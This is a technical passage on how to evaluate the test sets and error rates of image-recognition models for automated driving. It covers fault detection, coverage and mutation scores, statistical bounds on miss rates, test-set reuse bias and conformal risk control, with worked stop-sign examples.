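Suppose a model has 20 known faults. It makes 20 wrong predictions on each of two 2,000-image test sets, so its accuracy is 99% on both and can't distinguish them. In the first set, all 20 errors belong to one cluster, and the FDR is 5%. In the second, they belong to 18 clusters, and the FDR is 90%.

Clusters only approximate causes. Two signs in snow may look alike even though the model misses one because of the snow and the other because of a sticker. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared the image features within each cluster by eye and found that most clusters, but not all, were coherent. A simpler check is to split the new images by condition and calculate the change in FNR for each group. If the change disappears when the engineers leave out the snowy images, the images from other conditions have not yet exposed a weakness.

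### Measures of the test set itself

Adequacy measures assess the test set without using the model's error rate. The simplest form of neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) extends this to pairs of neurons, so a complete test set must produce all four combinations of on and off for every pair. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and so 130,560 combinations. Sahu and Carlan synthesised the stop-sign images that produced an FNR of 98.33% to fill gaps in this kind of coverage.

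In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), Chen, Yan and colleagues question whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test. They began with 5,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, which covered 58.53% of the activity ranges of the network's neurons. Adding 5,000 images with adversarial noise raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%. Earlier studies had compared sets of different sizes, so the higher coverage they attributed to harder images could have come from having more images.

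Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size, with 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, across nine combinations of model and data. The five kinds of neuron coverage they studied generally correlated at most weakly with the share of inputs the model got wrong. Surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise adequacy values into intervals and measures the share of intervals that contain at least one test input, did better. One version correlated at least moderately with errors on more than half of the nine combinations.

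An image can also have a high surprise value because it is irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic signs. Testers can exclude such images by setting an upper limit, but Chen and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose that limit.

Under the standard rule for the mutation score, a test set exposes a mutant (a faulty copy of the model) if it contains at least one image that the original model classifies correctly and the mutant does not. If the original model misclassifies every image in a set, its accuracy and the set's mutation score are both 0%. Step 3 of Sahu and Carlan's process would accept this set as highly effective.

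Mutation testing can therefore justify keeping images that the model handles well. If it recognises every sign in a batch taken at dusk, step 3 labels the batch ineffective. The same images may be valuable after a software update, because they could reveal that the new version has become worse at dusk. Engineers who use step 3 as a strict filter would throw them away, along with the evidence that the model works in that light. It's better to record coverage and performance separately:

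| Coverage | Score on the new images | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Worse | The new conditions expose a weakness, if the images pass the checks |
| Rises | No worse | The model handles the new conditions, and a sample is worth keeping |
| Unchanged | Worse | The images are harder than earlier ones, or the labels omit a condition such as fog |
| Unchanged | No worse | The images add little for now |

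*DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) turns mutation testing into a fitness function. Its search rewards images that the original model gets right and a mutant gets wrong, and it also rewards diversity. The mutants imitate real mistakes, such as training with wrong labels or too little data. In tests on handwritten digits and on estimating where a person is looking, the new images increased the number of mutants detected by 63% on average. When the researchers hid one mutant during the search, the extended test set still detected it 82% of the time.

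These mutants are slow to produce because the software has to train each one from scratch. It normally trains each one 20 times, to separate the effect of the fault from random variation between training runs. A faster method alters a model that has already been trained, for instance by shuffling some of its weights. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues timed both methods on a small digit recogniser. Altering the trained model took less than 49 minutes, while training the mutants from scratch took more than 123 hours.

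The result also depends on the formula. In one of their examples, four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7 expose both mutants, so the standard score is 100%. Another formula counts how many of the ten digit classes the images make each mutant fail on. The first mutant fails on two classes and the second on three, so the score is 5/20, or 25%.

### Predicting fault detection with TEASMA

A tester might want a fixed target, such as a mutation score of 80%. The results for *TEASMA* show why this doesn't work. For a network that classifies pictures of clothing, a mutation score of 0.8 went with an FDR of about 0.8. For another that reads house numbers, the same score went with an FDR of only 0.2. *TEASMA* therefore learns the relationship for each model separately:

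1. Run the model on its training images and cluster the errors into faults.
2. Draw many subsets of different sizes from the training images, and calculate the adequacy score and FDR of each.
3. Fit a curve, or a regression tree if no simple curve fits, that predicts FDR from the adequacy score.
4. Calculate the adequacy score of a new, unlabelled test set and read off its predicted FDR, with a range of uncertainty.

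The engineers pay for labels only if the predicted FDR is high enough. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of model and image collection. They compared four adequacy scores, including input distribution coverage, which measures how well the images cover combinations of learned visual features.

| Adequacy score | Lowest R² between predicted and actual FDR | Average error in predicted FDR |
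|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Surprise coverage, based on distance | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Surprise coverage, based on likelihood | 0.79 | Not compared |

R² is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line. The error is the root mean square error, so if the FDR predicted from the mutation score is 0.70, the actual FDR will typically be within about 0.1 of that. Mutation score took about five times as long to run as distance-based surprise coverage and about eight times as long as input distribution coverage. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues still recommend it for highly critical systems.

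The likelihood-based version did best in the study by Chen and colleagues, but here it failed badly on two models, whose actual FDR was about eight times the predicted one. Chen and colleagues measured the share of wrong predictions in sets of equal size, while *TEASMA* measured the number of distinct faults in sets of different sizes. Larger sets find more faults and also tend to have higher coverage, so set size could account for part of *TEASMA*'s success. Comparing its predictions with ones based on size alone would show how much the adequacy scores add.

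*TEASMA* gives a reason not to trust high accuracy by itself. If a model scores 99% on a test set with a predicted FDR of 0.1, the set probably misses most of the known faults, and the high score may only mean that the images were easy. If the predicted FDR is 0.9, the same accuracy is much better evidence that the model will do well on similar images.

But *TEASMA* assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. If the training set contains no snow, no cluster represents failures in snow, and a test set of clear images can reach an FDR of 1 without testing for them. *TEASMA* is suited to judging test images like those in the training set, but engineers still need scenario coverage and the change in FNR to judge a batch of snowy images. The evidence comes only from image classifiers, so it may not carry over to object detection or segmentation.

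ADEPT, the 2026 software by Kao and colleagues, makes such comparisons easier to run. Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which industrial developers describe existing tools as hard to use, partly because each has its own set-up and some have no public code. ADEPT runs all its measures, including both kinds of mutation testing, from one command line. It stores intermediate results, such as the mutants, so engineers can assess a second test set without generating them again, and it reports the running time with each score. It works with models built in Keras, a common programming library. The researchers present no new evidence on which measure best predicts faults, so a team using ADEPT still has to calibrate the scores on its own model, as *TEASMA* does.

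## What the measured score can support in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each claim. The stop-sign model's 32.6% false negative rate (FNR) in simulated snow is good evidence that snow is a weakness. It doesn't show that the model will miss 32.6% of signs on the road, because every test image had snow in it. Sahu and Carlan caution that results on a test set are hard to extrapolate to the whole operational domain.

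To estimate the rate in use, engineers weight the FNR of each condition by the share w of signs that the car meets in that condition:

overall FNR = Σ w_c × FNR_c

If 2% of the stop signs are in snow and the original test images represent the other 98%, the overall FNR is 0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6%, or 3.9%. If 10% were in snow, the FNR would be 6.3%.

The shares have to be based on the number of signs, not hours of driving, because a car passes more stop signs per hour in town than on a motorway. They also have to cover every condition. The original images come from the German traffic-sign benchmark, which was compiled from about ten hours of video, all recorded in daylight (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012, *Man vs. Computer*). If the car passes 20% of its signs at night, the overall FNR could be anywhere from 3.2% to 23.2%, depending on how many of those signs the model misses.

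Within each condition, the engineers must choose the images without looking at the model's results. If a search kept only the snowy images on which the model missed the sign, the FNR for snow would be 100% and the weighted total 5.3%. No choice of weights can correct this, because the search has discarded the snowy images on which the model found the sign.

A model can be dangerous in some conditions even when its average miss rate is correct and meets the target. An average of 3.9% meets a target of 5%, but a car in the mountains in January may encounter every sign in snow, and would miss about a third of them. A safety argument therefore also needs a limit for each condition. Otherwise, the engineers have to exclude snow from the operational design domain and show that the car recognises snow and stops relying on the model.

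### How many signs a test needs

A model that misses nothing in a test may still have been lucky. If its true FNR is p, the probability of no misses among n independent signs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 signs, the bound is about 1%. Stricter targets need many more:

| Upper bound on FNR | Signs needed, with no misses |
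|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of signs needed to show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence from 299 to 473. The engineers should choose the number of signs before the test. If they keep adding signs until the result passes, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

The required number is roughly three divided by the target rate, and the same rule applies to whole vehicles. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) used data on New York taxis to estimate how far an automated car must drive without a critical crash to show that it matches human drivers. They calculated 401.4 million miles for 95% confidence and 122.8 million for 60%. They call these distances optimistic, partly because the calculation assumes crashes occur randomly and independently.

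### 270 images, but only nine signs

Sahu and Carlan give percentages without the number of images. The benchmark's test set contains 270 stop signs, according to a test report for another model listed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Nine misses out of 270 are 3.33%, and 88 are 32.6%. No smaller set of images could produce both percentages, so 270 is very probably the right number. The 98.33% on synthesised images must come from a set of a different size, since no whole number of misses out of 270 gives that figure. It would fit 59 misses out of 60.

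If the 270 images were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 1.5% to 6.2% for the original images and about 27% to 39% for the snowy ones. Weighting the lower and upper ends as before gives an overall FNR of roughly 2% to 7%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the original images, because the snowy images have a weight of only 2%. Testing more snowy images would help the engineers understand the weakness but would barely improve the estimate of the overall rate.

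The images aren't independent, however. For each physical sign, Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 images, spaced evenly over the time the car took to pass it. The 270 images therefore show only nine stop signs. Images of the same sign share dirt, lighting and obstructions, so the model tends to fail on several of them together. In the final round of the 2011 competition on this benchmark, one overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the best entry's errors.

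Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images per sign, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same sign. With 30 images per sign, the 270 images are equivalent to about 17 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and to nine if ρ is 1. Even if the model had recognised all nine signs, the 95% upper bound on the share of signs it misses would be 28%.

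Counting every frame of raw video overstates the evidence even more. The benchmark's camera took 25 images a second, so 300 images could come from 12 seconds in front of one sign. Near-identical images are especially common for stop signs, because cars approach them slowly.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making the physical sign the unit of the test. Each sign then gives one result, such as whether the car detected it before the braking point, and the formula for the upper bound applies. Collecting enough signs is hard. The benchmark contains 1,728 physical signs of 43 types, fewer than the 2,995 stop signs needed for a bound of 0.1%. Results from different signs can also be dependent if the car passed them all in the same snowstorm, in which case the engineers should count drives instead of signs.

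### Intervals for mean IoU

Mean IoU (mIoU) has no comparable formula because it isn't a proportion of independent successes. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so they can't be counted as independent observations. The usual score also pools pixels from all the images before averaging over classes, and each class may appear in a different number of images.

Resampling whole images, a method called the bootstrap, gives an approximate interval. For the 1,000 railway images, it works as follows:

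1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class over the drawn images, and compute mIoU.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The pooled pedestrian IoU on the four street images described earlier was 94.9%. If the software draws images 1, 3, 3 and 4, the model finds 95,000 of 105,000 pedestrian pixels, and the IoU is 90.5%. If it draws images 1, 1, 2 and 4, the IoU is 98.2%. If it draws image 3 four times, the IoU is zero. Four images are too few to say much about this model.

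To compare fog with clear weather, the software should draw both versions of a scene together and compute the difference each time. This cancels out part of the variation between scenes and gives an interval around the 13.8-point fall. If many images come from the same journey, the software should draw whole journeys.

The bootstrap can only resample the existing images. If a class appears in three of the 1,000 images, about 5% of the draws contain none of them, and the IoU for that class is often undefined or unstable. The method also fails for a model that missed nothing, because every draw gives an FNR of zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Engineers should use the exact upper bound in that case.

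A mean of per-image scores is easier to bound. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so for n independent images, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true mean is at most √(ln 20 / (2n)) below the measured mean. With 1,000 images, this margin is 0.039.

### Scoring the same images after retraining

Engineers normally use the failures they find to improve the model. Suppose they add the 88 snowy images with missed signs to the training data, retrain the model, and score it on the same 270 snowy images. A model that memorised the 88 images and still detected the other signs would have an FNR of 0% on this set, but its FNR on new snowy signs could still be 32.6%.

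The score can improve without the model getting better overall, even if the engineers keep the test images out of the training data. Suppose a search has collected 100 images on which the old model misses every sign. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, is no better overall but happens to find 40 of these signs. FNR on the set falls from 100% to 60%. The second model also misses signs that the old one found, but the search never collected those images.

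Repeated testing causes a similar bias. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true FNR of 5% and make independent errors on 270 independent signs. The best version would miss about seven signs on average, an apparent FNR of 2.6%. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions.

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that, in the first round of the traffic-sign competition, a few teams submitted many entries that seemed to differ only in their parameters. Tuning to the test set in this way biases the results, so the organisers limited each team to ten entries. For future competitions, they recommended a limit of three to five and considered hiding the exact ranking until the end.

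A team building a safety argument therefore needs at least two test sets. It can reuse the failure-seeking set after every update to check that old faults have not returned. The second set should represent normal operation, and the team should not use it to train the model, choose thresholds or compare versions. If the team studies and corrects the failures on this second set, the set becomes development data, and the next claim about FNR needs new images.

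The team has to separate the training and test sets by physical sign. If one image of a sign is in the training set and the next image from the same video is in the test set, the model is tested on nearly the same image it was trained on. A snowy copy of a training image belongs in the training set for the same reason.

### Conformal risk control

Engineers can also set a detector's confidence threshold to provide a guarantee on misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the calibration rule for box margins from yes-or-no failures to other bounded losses. In this case, the loss is the share of real objects in a calibration image that the detector misses. The software picks the highest confidence threshold at which (sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

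With 99 calibration images and a target α of 5%, the losses can total at most 4. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 5%. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 images, all without a miss.

That is only a third of the 2,995 signs in the earlier table, because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new images. A safety argument, however, concerns the one threshold in the finished car. Suppose each of the 99 images shows one sign, and the software sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest confidence score. The true miss rate is 5% on average over calibration sets, but it has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. Using the second-lowest score instead would reduce that chance to about 4% but cause more false alarms.

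*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested a closely related rule on two public detectors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Calibrated thresholds met miss-rate targets of 10%, 5% and 1% on average over 200 random splits of the test images. At the 5% target, the detectors raised an alarm on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the detector and how it combined its boxes. At the 1% target, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%.

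The 5% target covered all fire and smoke images together. The detectors still missed more than 8% of the images with smoke alone, but they missed few enough of the easier images to meet the target overall. Sandireddy points out that faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently at random from the same conditions satisfy this. As with the box margins, images from a search for failures don't, and neither do calibration images showing 30 views of each of nine signs when the new image shows a tenth sign.

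Weather can break the assumption badly. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated a YOLOv8x detector to miss at most 20% of objects. They tested it on a collection of real images in fog, rain, sand and snow. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the average miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%. On another collection, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back to the target but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the detector useless for automatic braking.

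Separate thresholds also require the car to know the weather, and the researchers' camera-based estimators could not reliably identify fog. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) instead gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one. Taylor and colleagues object that its guarantee contains a penalty for the remaining difference, whose size is unknown in practice.

In the weather study, the detector produced no box for 11% to 18% of objects, even at a minimum confidence of 0.001. No threshold can recover these objects, so a safety argument that needs an FNR of 5% can't use this detector.

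The loss must also never increase as the threshold falls. A loss based on missed objects meets this condition, because a lower threshold can only add boxes. A loss based on IoU doesn't, because the extra pixels may fall inside or outside the object. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) address losses that fail this condition. For the railway model, it would be simpler to control the share of track pixels that the model misses. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes this calculation for segmentation. Its formula should select the highest acceptable threshold, but the printed version selects the lowest, which would mark every pixel as track.

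A guarantee on misses places no limit on false alarms. Andéol and colleagues show a photograph in which their calibrated detector labels the moon as a kite, an error the rule does not penalise. The team can reduce false alarms by accounting for the calibration when training the model. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), this cut the false positive rate of a tumour segmentation model by 23% to 42% on average while still controlling FNR.

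The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels. In the images Andéol and colleagues used, one label marks a statue as a person, and some labels cover a single book while others cover a block of books. If the calibration labels leave out distant pedestrians, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Finally, the guarantee applies to only one version of the model. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) assumes that the model is fixed and that the images are exchangeable given its training data. After retraining, the engineers have to recalibrate the threshold on images that the new model was not trained on.
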